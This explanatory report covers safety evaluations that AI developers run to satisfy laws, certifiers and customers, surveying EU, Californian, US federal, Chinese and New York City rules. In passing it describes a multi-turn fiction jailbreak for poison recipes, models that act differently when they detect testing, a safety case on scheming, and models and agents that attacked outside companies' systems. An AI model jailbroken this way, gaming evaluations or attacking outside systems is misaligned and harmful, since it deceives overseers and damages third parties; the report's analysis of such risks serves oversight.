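# Safety evaluations that AI developers run because outsiders require them

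## Testing to decide and testing to satisfy others

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do harmful things, or does them in use. Companies that build large AI models run these tests before and after release to check, for example, whether a model will help someone make a weapon, write malicious software or leak private data. Some tests inform the company's own decisions, such as whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Others exist because a law requires them or because a certifier, rating body or customer asks for them. A compliance-driven evaluation is a safety evaluation that a developer runs mainly because an outside body requires or rewards it, whether or not the developer thinks the test is useful. A developer that doubts the test can meet the demand in full and learn nothing about its own product, while the outside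 body takes the result as evidence of safety.

### The tests and the words for them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes safety benchmarks as typically pairing prompts that target a harmful behaviour with a method for turning free-form answers into comparable outcomes. For example, a benchmark might contain a thousand requests for fraudulent e-mails. A person or a second model marks each answer as a refusal or as help, and the score is the share of refusals.

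In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try whatever might work instead of following a fixed list of questions. For example, a chemist might ask for the recipe for a poison, get a refusal, ask for a chapter of a novel in which a character makes it, and then spread the question over several conversations. Red-teaming mainly produces findings rather than a score. Its results depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full capability, and a capable model will look harmless if they don't try hard enough.

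An audit checks a company's systems or practices against stated criteria and ends in a report. Suppose a developer has a safety framework, a published policy that lists which capabilities it tests for and what it will do at each capability level. In it, the developer commits to testing before every release whether the model can help with nerve agents. An auditor asks for the records of the last five releases, finds the test in four of them, and reports that. The auditor does not need to judge whether the test was a good one.

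Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses an older wording: "the extent to which what was to be measured was actually measured". A model that refuses every message containing the word "kill" would do well on many lists of violent requests. It would also refuse a programmer who wants to kill a frozen process, and it might help a poisoner who avoids the word. The model's score would be real and repeatable, and two people marking the answers would agree on it, but the score would be a poor measure of safety. Regulators are giving benchmarks a growing role, yet problems with construct validity recur among the flaws that *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) collects from about 110 studies.

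*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets out the official vocabulary for certification. The first party provides the product. The second party has a user's interest in it, such as a customer. The third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as the first party, even if the consultant belongs to a separate firm. A statement that a product meets specified requirements is called a declaration if the first party makes it and a certification if a third party does. Such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. A rating is looser than a certification. An outside body grades the company, with or without its cooperation, and may work from public documents alone. An outside evaluator is any person or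 organisation, not part of the developer, that tests its systems or audits its practices.

### One result, two uses

Suppose a model refuses 970 of the thousand requests for fraudulent e-mails in the earlier example. The team that built it might conclude that the new training helped, because the previous version refused 940, or that 970 is still too few and the launch should wait. A salesperson can also show the figure to a bank, or a lawyer can show it to a regulator, as proof that the model is safe enough. Outsiders depend on such figures because they seldom test models themselves. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that policymakers and users rely on the results in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests.

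Outsiders often can't tell which use the developer had in mind. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) claiming that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims without their overseers' knowledge. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers each wrote down independently what they thought the document was for. Their answers included supporting a decision to deploy, giving stakeholders evidence they could follow, and helping to head off regulation. These are guesses, not DeepMind's own account, but one document could plausibly serve all of these purposes. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar mixture inside companies, where deployers want both to know whether a system is suitable for use and to enhance the brand, while regulators seek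 guarantees about safety and legal compliance.

The computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo draws a related distinction in *Compass and certificate*. A team can use a benchmark as a compass, to see which way improvement lies, and then only the order of the scores matters. When a benchmark serves as a certificate, it has to justify trust that a system is ready for use, so the level of the score must mean something. His evidence that a benchmark can work as a compass but fail as a certificate is a 2019 replication, in which researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. Accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, so the old scores were a good guide to which model was better but not to how accurate it would be on new photographs.

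The order can change when some developers train towards the test harder than others, and Koyejo does not claim otherwise. The distinction dates back at least to 1967, when Michael Scriven, a theorist of evaluation, separated formative evaluation, which people run during development to improve a thing, from summative evaluation, which they run at the end to judge whether it works. Mistakes in the two kinds of testing also affect different people. A team that misreads a test it runs to guide its own decisions wastes a training run, but if a regulator accepts a bad certificate, an unready system reaches people who had no part in the measurement. The regulator is also worse placed because it has to specify the required evidence in advance, and companies then optimise for that evidence, whereas a product team can run a small pilot before it commits.

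Koyejo separates the question of who acts on a score from whether that person reads it as a direction, like a compass, or as a level, like a certificate. A developer may need a level for its own use. When it decides whether to release a model, knowing that the model is safer than the last version does not settle whether it is safe enough. So a company that tells regulators a benchmark cannot certify anything has given itself a reason not to rest its own release decision on that benchmark. According to Koyejo, problems start when someone uses a score for a new purpose without new evidence that it is valid for that purpose.

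### Two questions

Two questions help classify a test. Would the developer run it if nobody asked? Could any result change what the developer does? The table shows the four combinations of answers for Pellworth, an invented company that sells a chat assistant to banks.

| | Some result could change Pellworth's plans | No result could change them |
|---|---|---|
| Pellworth would run the test unasked | Before each release, staff spend a week trying to make the assistant reveal one customer's balance to another. If they succeed, the release waits. | Engineers run a famous public benchmark on every new model, partly from habit, and the score goes into the launch announcement. The launch date does not depend on it. |
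| Pellworth runs the test only because someone asks | A large bank will not sign without a red-teaming exercise by a security firm that it picks. Pellworth would never have paid for one, but it repairs the holes that the firm finds. | A public agency buys only from companies whose models refuse at least 95% of 500 listed requests. Pellworth's engineers think that no real user writes like that. |

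Both tests in the bottom row are compliance-driven, because that depends only on the first question. The second question separates the two, since Pellworth learns something from the bank's exercise but not from the agency's list. The agency's list is a required test, meaning the particular test that an outside body prescribes or accepts, and its pass mark is 95%.

Any test with a pass mark, including the agency's list, can change what a company does. If Pellworth's model scored 93%, the engineers would train it to refuse requests phrased like those on the list until it reached 95%. The second question should therefore be read more narrowly, as whether a result could lead the company to change the product or the release because of what the result indicates about harm, and not merely to pass. The agency's list still belongs in the bottom right corner, because Pellworth would do the extra training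 only to sell to the agency.

A developer can also trust a test that it is required to run. Suppose a new law obliged every company in Pellworth's line of business to check for leaks between customers before each release. Pellworth already does this and would continue if parliament repealed the law. The law might add a duty to keep records, but it would not make the test compliance-driven. Tests by outsiders also sometimes lead to repairs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the government institutes that test advanced models before release in Britain and the United States have found safety issues, which the developers then addressed. It is not known whether the developers would have found these issues unprompted.

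The second question has a counterpart in decision theory, where a test has value for a decision only if at least one possible result would lead to a different choice. A little arithmetic shows how a test can carry real information and still fail this condition. Say Pellworth's managers put the chance of a serious flaw in a new model at 2%, and would hold the release if that chance rose above 10%. A flawed model fails a certain test half the time, and a sound model fails it one time in ten. After a failure, the chance of a flaw is

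(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 9%.

The failure more than quadruples the managers' estimate, but they release the model anyway. With a sharper test, which nine in ten flawed models fail but only one in twenty sound ones do, the same calculation gives about 27%, and the managers delay the release. They would also have delayed it after the first test if they had lowered their limit to 5%. So a "no" to the second question may come from a weak test or from managers who accept a lot of risk, and an outsider who sees only that the release went ahead cannot tell which.

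Both questions are about what a company would do in circumstances that may never arise, and people in the same company may disagree about the answer. The safety team may want a test that the sales team regards as paperwork. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from model developers about evaluations of social impact. One said that these evaluations often run only if they help adoption or business metrics "or if regulation forces us", while another described them as a way to make an informed decision about risk.

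### Neither fraud nor publicity

Compliance-driven evaluation need not involve fraud, such as inventing a score or testing one model and selling another under the same name. Pellworth can put all 500 requests to the model it sells, mark the answers fairly, report 97%, and still learn nothing from the test.

California required companies that tested driverless cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the moments when the automated system gave up control or a human driver took over. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a company can measure such events consistently and report them accurately while the count still fails to support a claim about comparative safety. If one company drives 100,000 miles in a quiet suburb with ten disengagements, and another drives 100,000 miles in a city centre with fifty, the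 second company's rate is five times the first's, but the streets may account for all of the difference. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies.

Lin and colleagues are concerned with outsiders who read too much into the figures, and they offer an argument rather than new measurements. A fairly safe inference is that the operator's own engineers are unlikely to learn anything from the total they file with the state, because the operator usually has the fullest record of mileage, sensor data and failures.

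Publicity is different again, because nobody demands it. Pellworth's launch-day benchmark is an example, and one benchmark developer told Li and colleagues that companies often publish safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. In practice, though, publicity can turn into a requirement without anyone writing a rule, because once enough customers expect to see a certain score, a company that leaves it out has to explain why.

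### What evidence there is

No known study counts how often developers run safety tests that they distrust, or tests that could not have changed their plans. The wider research on company practice would not easily produce such a count. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of how companies handle fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the studies; 28 used surveys, and two ran controlled experiments. Practitioners in some of these studies feared that documentation was becoming a compliance exercise, but their fears do not show how often this happens. In the neighbouring field of data quality under regulation, most of the people interviewed for *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) were driven by audits, legal duties and fear of fines.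 However, the study selected people with experience of compliance demands, so they do not represent the industry as a whole.

Any argument that the practice exists, or about how it works, therefore has to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence. In interviews, some practitioners describe their motives, but they are few and usually anonymous. Laws and standards specify what a developer must test, and sometimes how much leeway it has. Company reports contain the results that developers chose or had to publish, and occasionally a remark on how little weight a result carried. In audit studies, researchers check what companies did after a testing rule took effect, which is closer to direct observation but covers only a few rules. Economic models predict what a profit-seeking company would do under given rules, but the predictions are only as good as the assumptions about what the company wants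 and what the outsider can see.

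## What laws and public pledges require developers to test

Laws on the most advanced AI models mostly require developers to have a testing procedure and follow it. China's content test for chatbots and New York City's audit of hiring software are exceptions, because the law specifies the test. Elsewhere, the developer usually decides what to test, how thoroughly to test it and what result is acceptable. Readers can judge how much that freedom matters by asking, for each law or pledge, whether the developer must run a test, who chooses it, who sees the result and what depends on the result.

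### The European Union

The EU AI Act places its heaviest testing duty on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can serve many different uses, like the models behind the well-known chatbots. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the whole EU market or to harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a wide scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The drafters of the detailed rules for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act.

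Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. They must also attack their own models to find weaknesses, and document the attempts. These requirements have applied since August 2025, but the article doesn't list specific tests or set a pass mark.

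The European Commission (the EU's executive) published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that adds some detail. Signing it is voluntary. A company may instead show in another way that it meets the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. For example, a developer whose model fails school chemistry questions would probably not need a laboratory trial to show that the model cannot help make a nerve agent.

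The Code also covers elicitation. Signatories must use methods that keep testers from underestimating the model and that match the abilities of the people who might misuse it, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Testers might give the model more computing time, better prompts or extra tools, or train it further for the task. Such choices can change a result a great deal. Suppose a model succeeds at a typical hacking task in 10% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of 10%. A tester who allows five, as a patient attacker would, should see at least one success in

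1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

of the tasks, if the attempts are independent.

Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators assess the model, and give them adequate access to it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says a developer may skip this step if the model is comparably safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator fail. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that the comparison rests on benchmark scores and on features such as architecture, and that developers usually have this information only for their own models. The first exemption therefore mainly helps a company that is updating a model it already sells. On the second exemption, Andrew Freedman, who heads the campaign group Fathom, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*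 that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. A company that starts looking two weeks before a launch could find that nobody is free, and the regulator would have to decide whether such a late search was a reasonable effort.

NPR also reports that the AI Act only recommends outside evaluators. Both accounts are right, because the requirement comes from the Code, which binds only the companies that signed it.

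By the time a model goes on the market, a signatory gives the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, a report on its evaluations and on why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises to go ahead only if the model meets them. The AI Office reads the report, but the signatory does not need its approval to release the model.

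Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from a provider and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The trade magazine etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, and that it is building its own secure test environments. Fines for poor safety measures can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of 20 billion euros, the limit would be 600 million.

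The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set, according to Mondaq, went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security, post-release monitoring and independent external evaluations. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, saw a clear danger that competitive pressure would lead companies to release products they had not tested enough. A request is only a preliminary step, but a developer that relied on an exemption from outside evaluation may now have to defend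 it.

### American states

California's SB 53, in force since the beginning of 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to write, publish, implement and comply with their own safety frameworks, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state's legislature, says each framework must describe, among other things, how the company identifies, assesses and reduces major risks.

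The law requires a developer to run whatever tests its own framework promises. If the framework promises a trial with professional biologists before every release, a company that skips the trial breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. If the framework promises only a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, running those questions is enough. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise less.

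The public can read the framework but does not see developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers send these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts them from public records requests. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent threat, they must report it to law enforcement within 24 hours, according to another committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025).

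New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits, starting in 2028. If the auditors only check a company's records against its own framework, they will accept a weak test.

In September 2026 California also began to regulate auditors. From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting certain AI audits in the state without registering. It covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and the auditor's report must record any deficiencies, the remedies and the limits of the audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations, which must show the state that they know how to assess AI risks and choose suitable methods. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, according to a summary on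 the legal site Mondaq. However, if someone sues a developer over harm from a model, having had an audit under SB 813 "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

Lawyers do not yet know how courts will read that phrase. Mondaq's summary suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, and advises developers to make a deliberate, documented decision about whether to have one. A developer could therefore have good reason to pay for an audit even if it expects to learn nothing from it. But an audit report that lists a serious weakness the developer never fixed could help the person suing. That risk gives the developer a reason to fix what the auditor finds, but also to prefer an auditor who finds little.

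### What California may require next

On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up both laws, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into outside companies' systems. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. The order also told the agency to consult national experts on four possible changes to the law:

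- placing verification organisations inside the large developers' laboratories for regular audits and evaluations
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include cases in which a developer loses control of a model

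The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November, with advice from the experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Its main proposal on testing would reverse the approach of SB 53. The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency. The state could also order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and developers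 could challenge the order in court.

The report also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies no longer hire their own, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Another recommendation is to shorten the normal deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

None of this binds developers unless the legislature acts. In late November, Newsom said that his staff had drafted the bills and that he wanted lawmakers to pass them within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

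### Congress and the White House

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to test frontier models. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Its duties would increase with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to the Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an earlier June draft of the wider package that would have required two outside audits a year for the largest developers and allowed fines of up to a million dollars a day.

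The bill would license competing verification organisations and let them choose the test methods. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for this model, says that developers and verifiers would be held to the same public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, says it would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (cited in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

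In September the bill was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. News coverage through the end of that month mentions no hearing. Democrats take control of the committee in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

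The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements in the meantime. In an executive order signed in June 2026, President Trump asked developers to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Lau and colleagues note that the order also directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process. The government would choose the test for developers that volunteer.

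On 29 September Trump presented the White House Accord, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia had signed. The companies pledge to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. According to NPR, all these steps are voluntary. The wording does not require the auditor to test a model, so a company could satisfy it with an audit of its paperwork.

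### Who should choose the test

The table compares the main demands as they stood at the start of December 2026. New York's law resembles California's SB 53.

| Demand | Must the developer run a test? | Who chooses it? | Who sees the result? | What depends on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Yes | The developer, within the state of the art | The AI Office, and outside evaluators for their part | Fines; in extreme cases, access to the EU market |
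| California's SB 53 | Whatever its own framework promises | The developer | The public in part; the state receives some assessments in confidence | Civil penalties for breaking the framework |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer decides whether to have an audit; the auditor brings the method | The developer, and possibly a court | Some possible help in a lawsuit |
| White House Accord | It pledges monitoring and an outside auditor or evaluator | The developer | The auditor or evaluator | Reputation |
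| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, through outside review | Licensed verifiers | The verifiers | The verifier's licence, among other things |
| California's November proposals | Yes, at every stage | Licensed verifiers, working from state standards | State regulators, unredacted | Compliance with the state's standards |

Every arrangement now in effect leaves most of the choice about what to test to the developer. The best argument for this is that nobody knows which tests a legislature should require. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Models also increasingly detect when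 they are being tested and may behave better as a result, so a test that worked on last year's model may give misleading results on this year's.

A test fixed in law would also become outdated. Legislators need months or years to amend a statute, while developers release new models several times a year. Once the test questions became known, companies could train their models on them. Fathom likewise warns against writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place", though it has a stake in the alternative because it promotes licensed verifiers. Developers also know their own models best. An engineer who has watched a model find a new way around a security filter can design a test for that weakness before any regulator has heard of it.

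The same knowledge lets a developer choose a test that its model will pass, without cheating. In the hacking example above, a company that allows one attempt per task can publish a score of 10% and describe its method accurately, while a stricter tester would have found 41%. The company could also test only in English or leave out tools that a real attacker would use. An outsider could not tell from the score that a harder test was available.

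Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, worries that companies may run tests just to reassure the public, and thinks that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, counters that organisations tend to do the minimum when they run an assessment only to meet a legal requirement. Both views appear in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, and neither is based on data about what developers do. The laws are also too new to have produced such data, because SB 53 is in its first year and the Commission has had its powers only since August. For now, the claim that developers will pick easy tests to satisfy these laws is an inference from their incentives.

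The two views are compatible if the minimum varies from law to law. Under SB 53 the company sets its own minimum, so O'Shaughnessy's worry applies fully. The EU Code sets a higher minimum, because a signatory that allowed its model only one attempt would have to explain why that counted as state-of-the-art elicitation. The Code also sends the reports of several rival developers to the same office, so if four companies give their models the tools of a real attacker and a fifth does not, officials can ask the fifth why. This works only as long as some developers do more than they must, because the companies and evaluators that build the best tests determine in practice what the state of the art is.

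California's November proposals and the FRONTIER Act would transfer the choice from the developer to a licensed verifier. A developer that can pick its verifier may still look for a lenient one, so California's report raises the idea of having the state assign verifiers. Even then, the verifiers would need standards precise enough that two of them testing the same model would reach the same verdict. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether the existing evaluations are sufficient. A state that sets the standards would have to specify in writing what is sufficient and defend that decision in court against companies that know the models better than it does.

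## Two tests written into law: China's content test and New York City's hiring audit

China and New York City each have a rule that requires a particular measurement. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must show that at least 90% of its model's answers to a set of test questions are free of 31 listed risks. An employer that uses certain kinds of software to screen job applicants in New York City must publish a ratio comparing how often the software favours each sex and race. Both rules leave companies a good deal of choice. The chatbot company can write its own test questions, and the employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

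### The Chinese test, step by step

The Chinese test is part of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any popular chatbot. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, some of which have to pass the test themselves, helped draft the standard alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

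The 31 risks fall into five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
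- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation, invasion of privacy or danger to someone's health
- two risks that matter only for sensitive services such as medical or financial information, namely grossly inaccurate answers and answers that are no use to the person asking

The company first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions in every language and medium that its service supports. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to

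17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130,

so the company can spread the remaining 870 questions as it likes. It also writes down how to decide whether an answer contains a risk, and it has to update the bank at least once a month.

Next, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and has people mark the answers. It also checks the answers to at least 1,000 questions automatically, using tools such as keyword lists or a classification model (a model trained to sort text into categories). In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing, so a company apparently can't reach 90% by filtering out bad answers afterwards.

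Two more question banks test what the model refuses to answer.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 marked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 questions on the 17 risks in the first two groups | 300 | At least 95% refused |
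| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 questions on 13 topics, such as China's political system, history, gender and health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test is there because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the other two. For example, a model should refuse to write a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the government, but it should explain how the National People's Congress works. A model trained to avoid every mention of the government would fail the last test.

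The 90% mark is in the standard's main text, but the 95% and 5% limits appear only in an appendix of reference methods. Under those methods, a model's output does not comply if it misses any one of the expected results.

### How a recommended standard becomes binding

The letter T in the standard's number marks it as recommended, so a company may in principle ignore it, but the filing procedure removes most of that freedom. Interim rules from 2023 require a company to file a generative AI service with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion.

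The standard's predecessor, a technical document from February 2024, connects the test to this procedure. According to AGORA's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a company that files should assess its service by the document's methods, either itself or through a third party, and submit a report. The company must record whether the service conforms to each provision. The authorities can also use the document as a reference when judging how safe a service is. The document already specified question banks of the same sizes as those in the standard.

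The 2025 standard likewise supports filing and is also a reference for the authorities and outside testing institutions. A company could presumably submit other evidence of safety, but it would have to persuade officials who judge its competitors by this standard. That makes the test close to compulsory, though this is inferred from how the procedure works, not from a count of rejected filings. The 2024 document also required companies building on someone else's model to choose one already on file with the authorities.

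CSET notes it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because competition is fierce and companies release new models quickly. The output test is probably easier to enforce than the rules on training data, because an official can type questions into a chatbot but cannot easily check whether every person whose details appear in the training data gave consent.

### A test that companies may train on

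Section 5.1 of the standard suggests ways to make a model safer during training. One is to build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model, and then retest the model. Assessors who follow the appendix look for evidence of such measures in the company's training records. Training on test questions is therefore an approved way to comply with the standard.

The standard gives this training bank and the bank used for the 90% mark different names, but its instructions for building them do not require different questions. A company could therefore train and test a model on the same questions.

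Suppose a model gives bad answers to 400 of a company's 2,000 test questions, a score of 80%. Engineers train it on those 400 until it answers 350 of them acceptably, which raises the score to 97.5%. The new score doesn't show whether the model has learned what makes a request harmful or only learned to recognise the wording of those 350 questions. A test of 2,000 new questions written by someone outside the company could show the difference, because the model should do about as well on them in the first case, while its score will stay close to 80% in the second.

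There is still a good argument for this approach. The government wants chatbots to stop producing certain content, and training them on examples of that content is an obvious way to do it. Retesting a model after each update also catches any that have become worse. Monthly updates to the questions help too, because the model will not have seen the newest ones. But none of this lets an outsider tell whether a model behaves better or has only learned to pass the test.

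The Wall Street Journal has reported that specialised agencies now prepare companies for the test. According to the summary in Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, they work like exam tutors, helping companies train their chatbots to meet the government's censorship requirements. The summary describes a 2,000-question exam in which models must refuse at least 95% of politically sensitive or subversive prompts, but this mistakenly combines two tests. The 2,000 questions belong to the test with the 90% mark, while the 95% requirement applies to a separate set.

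It is not obvious why companies would need agencies to help them prepare for a test that they write and mark themselves. One possible reason is that officials or outside institutions also test the models with their own questions, so experience with earlier filings would help. Another is that the work is tedious, since the three question banks together need at least 3,000 questions and monthly updates. The agencies' existence shows that some companies treat the test as something to prepare for, but not whether those companies think it is a bad measure of safety.

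### Political content and other risks

The tests are only partly ideological, although Telecomlive describes them that way. Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: inciting subversion of state power, inciting separatism, and harming national security, interests or image. A truthful but unflattering answer about the government might count as harm to the national image. The same group includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which developers in many countries try to keep their models from promoting. They also try to prevent other risks on the list, such as discrimination, defamation and leaks of private data.

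Still, the standard gives political content more weight than its share of the list suggests. Suppose a company writes only the minimum number of questions for each of the three political risks, which is 50 in the main bank of 2,000 and 20 in the must-refuse bank of 500, and its model fails all of them but handles every other question correctly. The model gets 150 of the 2,000 main questions wrong and passes that test with about 92.5%. It fails the must-refuse test because it answers 60 of the 500 questions and so refuses only 88%.

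The must-refuse bank does not have to cover the 14 commercial, personal and service-specific risks. With 20 questions on each in the main bank, a model could fail every question on nine of these risks and still score about 91%. A company could therefore pass with a model that regularly defames people and reveals trade secrets, as long as the model does well on the other questions. The test would not detect that the company was breaking other parts of Chinese law.

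The standard is part of what CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* describes as a set of detailed technical rules that aim, among other things, to keep politically undesirable information out of chatbots. The standard's list of risks does not name malicious software or biological and chemical weapons, although the 2024 document told companies to watch for AI that could help make them, deceive people or copy itself. A model that helps a user write a computer virus might still pass the 2025 test, unless an assessor counted the virus under a catch-all such as "other content prohibited by laws".

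### New York City's impact ratio

Employers use software to rank CVs, score video interviews and decide which applicants go forward. Such software can disadvantage people of one sex or race, and New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to make employers check for this. The city has enforced the law, which covers "automated employment decision tools", since 5 July 2023. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that employers and employment agencies may not use such a tool unless they ensure that it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. An independent auditor must do the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

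The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but most employers rent their tools from the companies that develop them. Customers therefore demand audits from developers, and some developers publish audits of their own tools.

The central measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio of a group = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose a tool screens 600 men and 400 women for a job and passes 300 of the men and 168 of the women to the next round. The selection rates are 50% for men and 42% for women. The men's ratio is 1, and the women's is

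0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84.

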